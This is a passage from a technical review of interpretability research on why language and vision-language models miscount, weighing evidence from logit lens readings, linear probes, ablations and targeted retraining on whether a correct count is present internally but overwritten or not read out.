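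The "writer" label identifies the component that changed the top-ranked answer, which may not be the one that contributed most to that answer's score. Suppose "12" has a score of 5.0 and "8" a score of 4.9. An MLP that adds 0.2 to "8" is labeled the writer, although earlier layers supplied nearly all of the winning score. Something like this seems to happen when the prompt is shortened to "Count 'apple' in:". Llama-3.2-3B still answers 14, but the lens shows 8 before and after layer 26. Venkatesh attributes the answer to score remaining from layer 11, where 14 briefly appeared.

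The table also weakens the claim that a correct count is overwritten. In Llama-3.2-1B the MLP replaces 12, which is as far from the correct count of 10 as 8 is. The lens shows 12 on entry to layer 14 at every length tested from 8 to 15, so the leading number at that point does not depend on the length. The method cannot test the claim for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because this model splits "10" into two tokens and the lens can only show single digits.

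Llama-3.2-3B fits the claim better. For a list of ten, the lens shows 10 on entry to layer 26 and 14 afterwards. But it also shows 10 on entry for lists of eleven and twelve, so at those lengths the MLP replaces one wrong number with another. For seven apples, the same MLP corrects a 6 to 7.

The best evidence for overwriting in this model comes from rewording the question. When Llama-3.2-3B is asked "How many times does the word 'apple' appear", 10 is again the leading number before layer 26, but the MLP doesn't replace it and the model answers 10. With the original wording, the MLP replaces 10 with 14. Two other wordings produce the answer 8, and in both the lens already shows 8 before layer 26, so that layer has no leading 10 to replace.

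### Removing the writer

Venkatesh set the output of layer 14's MLP to zero in Llama-3.2-1B, which should let the correct count through if the MLP blocks it. The change never corrected a wrong answer. The model still answered 8 for lists of nine and ten words, and it answered 16 for lists of eleven, twelve and fifteen.

This result does not rule out the MLP as the cause, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when an attention layer was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest. Still, if removing the MLP does not recover the right answer, there is no evidence that the MLP was overwriting it.

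The result in Llama-3.2-3B is more favourable. Here Venkatesh also used mean-ablation, which replaces the MLP's output with an average output instead of zeros.

| Words in list | Normal answer | Answer after mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 14 | 14 |

The average error over these four lengths falls from 2.5 to 0.75, and the answer again rises with the length. The ablated model also counts lists of eight and nine correctly. This is good evidence that information about length was available and that the MLP kept it from affecting the answer. It does not show that there was a hidden correct answer, since the ablated model still gets the main test prompt of ten apples wrong.

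Setting the same MLP's output to zero gives different answers from mean-ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) suggests why. The researchers studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for much of the verdict. They moved the output of these neurons in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement. Zero- and mean-ablation correspond to different points on this scale, and the points vary from prompt to prompt. The two methods therefore change the output by different amounts, neither chosen for a reason.

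Llama-3.2-3B is well suited to a graded test because it fails with one wording and succeeds with another. Researchers could shift the output of layer 26's MLP in steps from its value under the wording that leads to the wrong answer to its value under the one that leads to the right answer. If the answer moved from 14 to 10, the case for overwriting would be much stronger.

This evidence suggests that the late MLPs overwrite the leading candidate for the answer but leave the count in the state, where probes can still read it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the leading candidate is sometimes correct before it is overwritten, and removing the MLP brings the answers closer to the correct count. Neither is true in Llama-3.2-1B, so something else must explain why that model never answers 10 even when probes can read 10 from its state.

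### Larger models and longer lists

The clearest cases of a wrong answer overtaking the right one in late layers come from larger models. Ait Hou and colleagues studied lists of 11, 13 and 15 words that Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-2-27B had miscounted. They supplied the first digit, "1", and used the logit lens to track predictions of the second digit through the layers. In all three models, the correct digit was more probable in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it in the late layers and ended with an average probability of 0.77 to 0.92.

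They then tried to undo the late step by multiplying one MLP's output by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. For each model, they tried 16 late layers, picked the best on half of the failures and tested it on the other half. This corrected 25% of failures in Qwen2.5-14B, 20% in Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B. An earlier trial had suggested about 69% for Gemma, but they had chosen and tested the layer on the same eight failures, which can give a misleadingly high rate.

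The intervention also makes some correct answers wrong. In Qwen2.5-32B, it fixed 84 answers and broke 182, so an MLP that seems to cause errors on some lists helps the model count others correctly. Ait Hou and colleagues also found different error patterns in different models, and they conclude that no single late-MLP overwrite explains them all.

Newer models still lose count, but at higher numbers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports tests of 205 models on strings of identical items. The typical model stopped counting reliably at 50 items and the best at 627, with Claude Fable 5 at 317. In six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, a linear readout from the early layers rounded to the correct count in 69% to 96% of cases. This share fell by 20 to 50 percentage points by the last layer, which broadly fits the view that the right count is overwritten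 before the output.

But those figures are for lists short enough for the models to handle. On longer lists, the readout did not give an exact count at any layer. In the early layers it still rose with the true count, though more slowly than on short lists, and in the last layer it fell as the true count rose. A late step may discard this rough estimate, but the models don't seem to have an exact count to overwrite. The case for overwriting is therefore strongest on short lists.

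### Letters within words

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a similar argument about prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". They tested Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and larger models did no better. Before instruction tuning, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

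The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on words that were not in its training set. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy depended on where they looked:

| Position | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single token within a word | Count in that token | Above 90% in early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% |

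The model has to produce its answer at the last position, so some of the information is lost before any late component could suppress it there. Even so, the probes seem to do far better than the models.

The two figures are not directly comparable. The probes chose among zero, one and any higher count that had 1,000 example words. For a rare letter, the only options may be zero and one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Long words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting length. Datta and colleagues argue that they need no control task because no word appears in both the training and test sets. That rules out memorising words, but a probe could still rely on their length.

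To locate the suppression, they applied the logit lens before and after each component and measured this gap:

gap = probability of the model's answer − probability of the correct answer

In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, attention in the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the widening, adding about 7.5 points.

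These averages are hard to interpret because they come from about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. On such prompts the gap must be positive at the end. It is usually near zero early on, because the lens gives all numbers little probability in the early layers, so it would tend to open late even if the correct number had never been ahead. The gap can also widen because "1" gains probability while the correct number loses none. For a model that answers 1 to almost everything, a late preference for "1" would explain the result without any suppression of a correct count. Researchers could check this by measuring the same components on words where the answer is 1.

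A late component that lowers the probability of a correct count may be part of a general damping effect. *The Hydra Effect* describes late MLPs that often lower the probability of the leading token, and Ahmad and colleagues found neurons in the intact model that oppose its current verdict. To show that a component interferes with counting in particular, researchers would need to find that it lowers the probability of correct counts more than that of other leading tokens.

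Datta and colleagues did intervene on the models, using activation patching between an original prompt and one with a different word, letter or both. Their score is the share of the original preference for the correct answer that returns:

restoration = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

If the preference is 2 in the original run and −1 in the altered one, a patch that moves it to −0.7 restores 10% of the difference, and a patch that moves it to −1.3 scores −10%. Most attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B restored less than 5%, and none seemed to specialise in carrying letter counts. One late head scored −10% to −15%, so copying its state from the original run made the correct answer less likely.

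That head is the study's best causal evidence for a component that works against the right answer. But the patching used only pairs in which the model already favoured the correct answer on the original prompt, while the suppression figures come from prompts it got wrong. The researchers also did not remove the suspected components to see whether accuracy improved, and they list not having tested fixes as a limitation. Their results make late suppression plausible for letter counting, but with less causal support than Venkatesh has for Llama-3.2-3B.

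### What supporters infer about unexpressed knowledge

Venkatesh concludes that errors in capable models "may more often be failures of expression than failures of representation". Repairing an error would then start with finding out which kind it is, because a model that never forms the count needs better training or a different architecture, while one that forms it and loses it late needs a change to the step where it is lost.

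The paper extends this idea to Qwen2.5-3B, which counts ten apples correctly but still answers 10 when one of them is replaced by "banana". In 10 of its 36 layers, the banana gets two to four times as much attention as an apple. Venkatesh describes this as another failure of expression. The attention pattern shows that the model treats the odd word differently, but not that it has worked out that there are nine apples.

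If this view is right, researchers could look for unexpressed knowledge by reading a model's middle layers and comparing the result with its output. A disagreement would be a warning sign. Halawi and colleagues likewise suggest that studying intermediate computations could help guard against harmful behaviour. They note that later researchers extended their work to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model is given.

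The counting experiments show a practical difficulty with this plan. The logit lens can be used without knowing any correct answers, but it gives 12 for ten apples just before Llama-3.2-1B writes the wrong number. A probe gives a much better estimate, but only after training on lists whose lengths the researcher knew. In the larger models, the lens shows the correct digit at middle depth, but someone who didn't know the answer would still have to decide which layer to rely on.

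## The view that the right answer is present but not read out

When Venkatesh removed the late MLP that makes 8 the leading answer in Llama-3.2-1B, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, so overwriting can't be the whole explanation. Such errors might also arise because the network holds the count in a direction that the output layer doesn't read, or because a few components that promote the right answer are outweighed by others that promote a wrong one. In both cases the right answer is available near the end of the computation, and a small change to the network should make the model output it.

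### What the output layer would need

Suppose the final state holds a count c along one direction. The output layer can choose the right digit if its row for each digit has a suitable component along that direction, plus an offset that is the same for every prompt. One solution is

score of digit k = k × c − k²/2

The digit nearest to c always gets the highest score. If c is 7.2, for example, the digits 6, 7 and 8 score 25.2, 25.9 and 25.6. Rows at right angles to the count direction can't produce this result.

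In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia looked for such a mismatch in three model families, Pythia, Qwen3 and Mistral, with most of the tests on Qwen3-8B. A typical prompt contains a paragraph that mentions cats and other animals, and asks how many cats there are. Linear probes recovered the count with an R² above 0.99. Garcia then measured the cosine of the angle between the probes' directions and the output rows for numbers. The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and its absolute value here was at most 0.032.

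Unrelated directions in a large space are nearly always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine has a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for Qwen3-8B (4,096 dimensions) and 0.031 for Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Garcia's average for Qwen3-8B is also 0.016, so the count direction and the digit rows are about as unrelated as two directions picked at random.

This is a lack of alignment, not a sign of active hiding. If training had moved the count to where the output layer couldn't read it, the cosines should be reliably smaller than chance. Garcia reports one value below chance, in Qwen3-14B, at 0.57 times the expected size. But the digit rows closely resemble one another (their average cosine in Qwen3-8B is 0.735), so measuring nine of them gives little more information than measuring one, and a random direction would often give a value that low.

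Garcia argues that the digit rows are not aligned with the count because training pulls each row towards the average state that comes before its digit. Most digits in ordinary text belong to dates, numbered lists and the like, so this training does little to align the rows with a count. In support of this, 3,000 steps of extra training on sums left the cosine at about 0.01 and lowered counting accuracy from 24.5% to 18.0%, while extra training on counting raised the cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy to 51.5%.

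The second result also shows that the cosine is a poor measure of what the output layer can read out. A model with a cosine of 0.028, still below the 0.032 that Garcia treats as no alignment, chose the right digit half the time.

The choice of direction matters too. A probe's weights are tuned to cancel out everything else that varies in the state, so they may not point in the direction the state moves as the count rises. That movement is what changes the output scores. Garcia also estimated the direction of movement from the differences between the average states for different counts, and got a cosine of 0.038. This is about three times the value for random directions, although Garcia describes it as near random. By comparison, a probe for the token the model was about to output had a cosine of 0.115.

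### Where the probe reads the count

Garcia's main probes read an average of the states at the counted words, such as every mention of a cat. No single position in the network holds this average, and a researcher must know which words to include before computing it. The output layer reads only the last position of the prompt, so a high R² for the average doesn't show that the count reached that position.

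Garcia also fitted a probe at the last position in layer 2 of Qwen3-8B. Its rounded estimate was right for 96% of prompts, so the count does reach that position. But layer 2 is near the start of a 36-layer network, and the output layer uses only the final layer's activations. The most direct comparison is at the final layer, where a linear classifier picked the right digit in every test case and the model's own output layer did so in 10%.

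The later layers seem to convert some of the count into a form the output layer can use. At the last position, the logit lens ranked the correct number first in 41.6% of prompts at layer 26, its best layer, and in 38.6% at the final layer.

### Retraining a small part of the model

If the output layer is the obstacle, retraining only its rows for the digits 1 to 9 should fix the errors. In Qwen3-8B, this means changing 36,864 numbers out of about 8 billion. Garcia compared this retraining with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to existing weights. The correction had 7.67 million trainable numbers and was applied to the parts of attention that help determine which tokens the model uses and what it copies from them. The table gives the accuracy on counting prompts when the first token had to be a digit and when the model could write freely.

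| Change to Qwen3-8B | First token must be a digit | Free generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Nine output rows retrained | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on attention | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Probe's rounded estimate used as the answer | 98.7% | 96.0% |

The 83.1% comes from five runs that mixed counting words, counting letters and addition. Three runs on counting words alone reached 94.5% to 97.0%.

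The nine new rows help the model choose among digits. On three other tasks (counting letters, addition and the length of a list), they raised accuracy to between 98% and 100% when only digits were allowed. They failed in free generation because the model stopped producing digits. In a separate test of 2,000 prompts, no digit appeared within the first eight tokens. When Garcia blocked all non-digit tokens during generation, accuracy was 59.2%, close to the 60.7% in the table.

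This points to a weakness in the digits-only test, which takes the highest-scoring digit at a step where the unmodified model was not about to output a digit. With a chat format and room to reason first, Qwen3-8B counted correctly in 91% of cases, although its highest-scoring digit at the first step was right in only 22%. Much of the gap in this model is therefore between an answer forced too early and the answer it gives when it can finish reasoning.

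Garcia concludes from the LoRA result that the fault lies in how attention passes the count along. With one training run each, however, LoRA on the MLPs reached 96.0% in free generation and LoRA on attention only 63.5%. Garcia still favours attention because the output layer ranked the correct digit 9th at the point measured after LoRA on attention, compared with 3,384th after LoRA on the MLPs. But a model that always outputs its top-ranked token can't output one ranked 3,384th, so the ranking must describe a different point from the one where the model produced the digits.

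The LoRA result shows that Qwen3-8B needs little training to count well in one step. It doesn't show whether the model already had an exact count that wasn't read out, because several million trainable parameters are also enough to learn a new way of counting.

### Correct components outvoted by faulty ones

Attention heads and MLPs each add to the residual stream, so researchers can apply the output layer to each addition separately to see how much that head or MLP raises or lowers each token's score. A model can give the wrong answer even when some of these components raise the right token's score.

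Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found this in seven language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete lines of code such as `print(str(str(345`, which needs three closing brackets. Their vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the task is to choose one of four tokens. All seven models were nearly perfect when the line needed one or two brackets, but not when it needed more:

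| Model | Three brackets needed | Four brackets needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

For every attention head, and for every MLP neuron likely to affect these tokens, the researchers checked which of the four tokens it raised most. They called a mechanism sound if the head or neuron behind it was right at least 70% of the time for at least two of the four bracket counts. Requiring two rules out a head that always favours `))))`, which would be right on every line that needs four brackets without tracking anything.

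In CodeLlama-7b, only 34 of the 1,024 heads passed by reaching 70% accuracy for at least one bracket number, and seven of those did so for more than one. A single head in layer 30 was right almost every time for all four bracket numbers, beating the full model's average of 96%. It attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open.

MLP neurons are more limited. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so it can promote one set of tokens when the number is positive and another when it is negative. When the line needed one bracket, one neuron in CodeLlama-7b had an average multiplier of −1.04, which promoted `)`. When the line needed four, the average was 1.29, which promoted `))))` but also `)))`. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion and found it throughout the seven models. Even the components that reliably promoted the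 right token sometimes promoted wrong ones too.

Errors then arise when the contributions of unreliable components add up to more than those of sound ones. Suppose a sound head adds 3 points to `))))`, while a dozen unreliable components together add 4 points to `)))`. The model outputs three brackets when it needs four. Multiplying the sound head's output by 1.5 gives `))))` 4.5 points, so the model outputs four.

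The researchers tried this on the real models by ranking the heads by how many bracket numbers they handled well and how reliably they raised the right token, then multiplying the outputs of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% for both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four bracket numbers except GPT-2 Small, which still failed at four brackets for reasons the researchers could not identify.

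Strengthening 20 heads did little harm to general coding. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama2-7b went from 11.6% to 17.1%, Pythia-6.9b from 10.4% to 11.0% and CodeLlama-7b from 30.5% to 29.9%. The method also helped with some arithmetic. Pythia-6.9b improved from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction.

This is stronger evidence than a probe score, because the signal comes from the model's own heads, passes through its own output layer and changes the answer when amplified. One of its two main weaknesses is that the test is narrow. All the prompts for a given bracket number are identical except for a three-digit number, so the study effectively uses four prompts, and the researchers chose the heads and tested them on the same four. They acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit. Also, no bracket closes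 before the end of the line, so the nesting depth always equals the number of opening brackets. A head that only responds to repeated copies of `str(` would do well on this test but could fail on `print(str(3) + str(4`, which has three opening brackets but needs only two closing ones.

The second weakness is that amplifying a correct signal can fix an answer regardless of what caused the error. To show that faulty components caused the errors, researchers would need to weaken those components and see the right answer emerge. The experiments do show that the models have more than one way to produce the right answer. In Pythia-6.9b, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%.

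It is also debatable whether a model "knows" the answer when one head out of a thousand has it. The researchers found the head in CodeLlama-7b by checking every head against the correct answers. They report no evidence that the model treats this head as more reliable than the rest, and if it did, the head would presumably have more influence on the output.

### Miscounted pictures

Models that take images as well as text often miscount objects. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning* (Alghisi, Roccabruna et al., 2025) traced these errors in seven models to the step from the last layer to the output. Retraining only the output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%.

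El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, showed four models photographs and pictures of one to nine simple shapes. They trained separate probes on the same internal states to predict the true count, the model's answer, and whether that answer was wrong. The probes for the true count scored best in earlier layers than the probes for the answer. The two kinds of probe also relied on different directions, which were nearly at right angles for the more flexible probes.

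As with Garcia's cosines, two directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular by default. Flexible probes can also make the same predictions with different weights, so two probes trained on the same labels from different starting points might look just as unrelated. Comparing two such probes would show how much of the difference reflects a real split between the true count and the answer.

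El-Shangiti and colleagues also pushed the internal state of the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, along the direction from the model's answer to the true count. On pictures with varied colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%, while random directions never helped. This direction can therefore influence the output, but the experiment doesn't show that the model had the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction for each picture.

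The researchers used the error detectors in a more practical test. When a detector flagged an answer, they told the model that the answer was definitely wrong and asked again. For comparison, they also did this for every picture, whether or not the answer was flagged.

| Model and images | First answer | Asking again every time | Asking again if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B, varied shapes and colours | 26.5% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
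| InternVL2-4B, varied shapes and colours | 34.6% | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, varied shapes and colours | 79.3% | 84.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, photographs | 79.9% | 89.0% | 88.6% |

The detector's accuracy contributed little to the gain of 15.6 percentage points in InternVL2-4B, since asking again every time did slightly better. In such cases, the detector saves computation. The detector's choices mattered for InternVL2-1B, where asking again every time lowered accuracy on these pictures. The detector helped this model even more with another follow-up prompt, which asked for a careful step-by-step recount. On pictures with one colour and varied shapes, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 39.3% when the detector chose which answers to question, but only to 27.4% when the researchers questioned every answer.

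These gains don't require a hidden count. With the first prompt, on the pictures in the table, InternVL2-1B corrected only 8% to 10% of the mistakes that the detectors flagged. A model that knew its first answer was wrong and guessed among the other eight numbers would correct 12.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 25% to 31%, so its second answers were better than guesses. With the step-by-step prompt, InternVL2-1B also beat guessing, since the size of its gain implies that it corrected at least a fifth of its mistakes. But with that prompt the model may have counted again, which could explain the improvement even if there was no correct count in the first attempt.

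High detector scores also need a baseline. The detectors for InternVL2-1B had F1 scores above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are flagged.) This model miscounts about three pictures in four, so a detector that flags everything would already score about 0.85, if wrong answers are the class being detected. The researchers warn that detectors trained on the model's image-processing part probably recognise crowded pictures rather than mistakes, because models make more mistakes on crowded pictures. The same shortcut could help detectors in later layers.

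Another experiment separates detecting objects from counting them. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. Its accuracy on pictures with 50 to 99 stones was 0%. A probe still identified which of the board's 361 points held black stones, and summing its outputs gave the right total for up to 120 stones. But the researchers did the sum outside the model, so this shows only that the model detects each stone.

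Pang and colleagues have better evidence that the model also registers quantity. It judged whether a board and a string of characters held the same number of items with more than 70% accuracy across most of the range from 50 to 99, and guessing would give 50%. The model therefore used a quantity that it couldn't state. An approximate sense of quantity might be enough for that score, so the result doesn't show that the model had an exact count.

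### Miscounted repetitions in videos

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, asked models how many times an action repeats in a video. They cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 repetitions and generated simple animations, such as a flashing disc or a swinging pendulum. They then compared the answers of two models, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with the predictions of a linear probe trained on 1,000 labelled clips. The probe used the final layer's activations at the last position of the prompt.

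| Videos and model | Average error of the answer | Average error of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise, Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Animations, Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Animations, Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |

A Cosmos-Reason2-8B probe trained on shuffled labels had an average error of 6.57 on the exercise clips, about the same as random guessing. This control is easy to beat, since always answering 10 gives an error of 5.0. Clip length is a more plausible shortcut, because clips with more repetitions tend to be longer. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also tested this, and among clips of similar length the probe trained on the correct labels had an error of 2.87, compared with 4.59 for the model's answers. The probe therefore uses information beyond clip length, but it gave the exact count for only about a quarter of the exercise clips.

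The probes did far better on the animations, where their estimates were within one of the true count in more than 90% of clips, but these results have a different problem. At the study's standard settings, both models see only 16 frames of each four-second animation. A clip with 14 to 20 flashes therefore has about one frame per flash or fewer, so most of the flashes are not visible as separate events. The models' answers for these clips were too low by about 14, so they typically answered around 3, which may be a reasonable description of the frames they received. A probe trained on labelled clips can learn which pattern of frames goes with the label 17, but the models had no such labels to learn from.

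On exercise clips with 20 repetitions, increasing the number of frames per repetition from one to eight cut the average error of Cosmos-Reason2-8B from 14.0 to 4.6. Khoshnoodi and Bargal point out that this is still worse than its error of 2.5 on clips with five repetitions. As a share of the true count, however, the error is smaller on the 20-repetition clips, at 23% compared with 49%.

### Is a linear probe a fair match for the output layer?

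Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that their probe has no unfair advantage. Like the output layer, it rescales the final state and then multiplies it by a table of weights. The probe therefore has no more capacity than the output layer, so if the probe recovers the count, the output layer could have too. They conclude that the fault lies in the output step, not in the model's internal state.

The argument is right that if a linear probe succeeds, some set of output weights would give the right answer from the same state. But the probe learned from 1,000 clips labeled with the correct counts and only had to choose among 20 numbers, while the output layer learned to predict every kind of text and has to choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary. The probe's success shows what a layer trained for this task could extract, which is more than the model has learned to extract.

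The probe and the output layer also have different options at the position where the probe reads. These models write numbers digit by digit, so the first token of any count from 10 to 19 is "1". Even a perfect output layer couldn't produce 14 in that step, whereas the probe can. The researchers therefore also compared the scores of the words "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. Qwen3-VL-8B scored "fifteen" highest whatever the true count, and Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored "eighteen" highest. But the prompt had asked for an integer, so the scores for these words may mean little.

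Garcia's results show how much training can matter when capacity is equal. Nine retrained output rows and a nine-way linear classifier are essentially the same kind of readout, since both give each digit a weighted sum of the final state and pick the highest. The retrained rows reached 60.7%, or 67.5% with a different training method, while the classifier reached 100%. Since capacity is equal, the gap must come from the prompts, the training or other details of the two experiments. If two readouts of the same form can differ this much after training on the same task, an output layer without that training could fall much further behind without being defective.

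A linear probe may also do some of the counting itself. In Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a probe on the exercise clips already had an average error of 2.91 after the first layer of the language model, compared with 2.49 at the end. Always answering 10 gives an average error of 5.0, so the probe achieved more than 80% of its final improvement over that baseline after just one layer. The probe may be combining visual details that pass through the network largely unchanged, such as movement speed, into an estimate that the model never made.

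## The view that a readable variable may not be used

A probe can mislead by estimating a count that the model never made. Sceptics add that even when a network computes a quantity correctly and a probe reads it correctly, the quantity may have no effect on what the network does. A tree's rings record its age, but the tree doesn't grow any differently because someone could count them. On this view, a probe shows what a researcher can learn from a network's state, which may be more than the network can act on.

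After a network has read a short string, its states may together preserve the whole string. A powerful enough probe could then work out anything that follows from the string, such as the depth at every position or whether the number of square brackets is prime. If readability were enough for knowledge, the network would know all of this. Linear probes can read fewer of these facts, but a fact they can read may still have no effect on the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a general problem for probing, which relies on information (activity that correlates with the state of the world) rather than use (activity that plays a role later in the system).

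### Removing the directions that probes read

Sharma and colleagues tested the argument on networks with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained basic networks on Dyck-(20, 10) and others on four harder versions, up to Dyck-(40, 18). They looked for three quantities: depth, the stack top, and the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes how the string nests. For distance, they fitted a table of weights B that turns the 64 numbers of a state h into 32, so that for any two brackets i and j

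length of (Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ) ≈ tree distance between i and j

They then removed the probe's directions from the residual stream and, for comparison, the same number of random directions. Removing the depth direction from the harder networks did not reduce their accuracy. For distance, the table shows a basic network's loss of accuracy on long-distance brackets.

| Directions removed, out of 64 | Loss with the probe's directions | Loss with random directions |
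|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Random directions probably do so much damage because each overlaps slightly with everything in the state, including the type of bracket to close. The leading directions of the distance probe seem to overlap with hardly anything used to produce the output. The 45.8 points in the last row are an average, and the spread of the results is as large as that average.

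The stack top gave the opposite result. In the harder networks, 98% to 99% of the second layer's attention went to the most recent unclosed bracket. When Sharma and colleagues masked that one link, which forces its weight to zero, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking a random link lowered accuracy by only 0.014, which is unsurprising because a random link carries almost no attention. Masking the link to the unclosed bracket reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing the type. With 20 bracket types, accuracy was 4.6%, compared with 5% for guessing. With 30 types both figures were 3.3%, and with 40 types accuracy was 2.2% to 2.7%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The networks therefore had no other way to identify the bracket's type.

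Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on simple English sentences. Each sentence had one subject and up to three phrases with other nouns, as in "the key near the cabinets", and the network had to choose a singular or plural verb. Four networks were right in 99.2% to 99.4% of cases. Masking the link from the verb to the subject reduced three to chance accuracy, while the fourth failed only when the link was masked in both layers. As with brackets, patching gave full recovery after the second layer's attention.

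These results confirm that the network relies on a single lookup in sentences too, but they don't show that a readable variable goes unused. The counterpart to bracket depth was the number of distracting phrases, which a probe could read on familiar sentences but not on unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues report no attempt to remove this variable, and a probe's failure on new sentences is weak evidence about whether the network uses it.

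### Was depth removed too late?

In the two-layer design by Yao and colleagues, the second layer uses depth to find the open bracket that must be closed next. After that, the network has the bracket's type and no longer needs depth to choose the closing bracket. Deleting depth at that point would not change accuracy, even if the network had relied on it entirely to find the bracket.

Sharma and colleagues don't say exactly where they removed the directions, but their description suggests it was after the attention step. They trained the probes on the output of the final block and removed the random directions "in the same layer". If they removed the probe's directions there too, the experiment can't show that the model doesn't use depth. It shows only that the output layer doesn't need the depth direction to choose the type of closing bracket, which is all that long-distance accuracy measures.

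The patching experiment also can't test whether the model uses depth. It copies a state between two runs that differ in the type of one opening bracket, and changing the type leaves the depth at every position unchanged.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues intervenes at the right moment, when a layer decides where to attend. The layer computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. The researchers removed the parts of the queries and keys that lie along the probe's directions. Attention to the stack top, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 for 16 and by 0.89 for 32. They conclude that the attention step probably uses what the probe reads. This is in tension with their main claim that depth and distance are readable but not used.

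The evidence that the model uses the variable also has gaps. Sharma and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, even though removing random directions hurt performance considerably in the earlier test. They also don't say which probe supplied the directions. A set of 8 to 32 directions fits the distance probe, since the depth probe has only one. The method may also remove too much. If one entry of the query is the sum of a depth signal and a position signal, deleting that entry to remove depth also removes position, and attention might then fail because the position is missing.

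Another result gives further reason to doubt the null result for depth. Sharma and colleagues also removed a direction for the type of the bracket on top of the stack. The final state must contain this type, because the output layer reads only that state and could not otherwise choose among 20 closing brackets. Yet removing the direction did far less damage than masking the attention link. They take this as a sign that the network uses the stack top in attention rather than in the residual stream. A simpler explanation is that 20 bracket types take up many directions, so removing one leaves most of the information in place. If the method can miss a signal that the network certainly uses, finding no effect for depth is weak evidence that depth is unused.

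Even a single number can survive the removal of its probe's direction. Take a state with two entries, the first holding depth plus some noise and the second holding only the same noise. A probe can read depth exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first. Removing the probe's direction then leaves half the depth plus the noise in both entries:

(depth + noise, noise) → (depth/2 + noise, depth/2 + noise)

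If the noise is small, a later layer could still recover the depth. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore proposes judging a removal by completeness (whether it fully removes the property) and selectivity (whether it leaves other properties alone). It measures both with new probes, trained separately from the ones that guided the removal. Sharma and colleagues report no such check.

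The strength of this evidence also depends on how well the original probes worked. In the basic network, the depth probe had an R² of 0.44 and a typical error of about 0.8 levels, so rounding its estimate would give the right depth only about half the time. The distance probe had an R² of −0.17, so the table of removed directions concerns a quantity that the probe could barely read. The depth result is better supported, because the depth probes had an R² of 0.71 to 0.89 in the harder networks, where removal did not hurt performance.

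The experiments show that the networks get the bracket's type through one attention link, but not whether depth helps to direct that link.

### A count that matters early and not late

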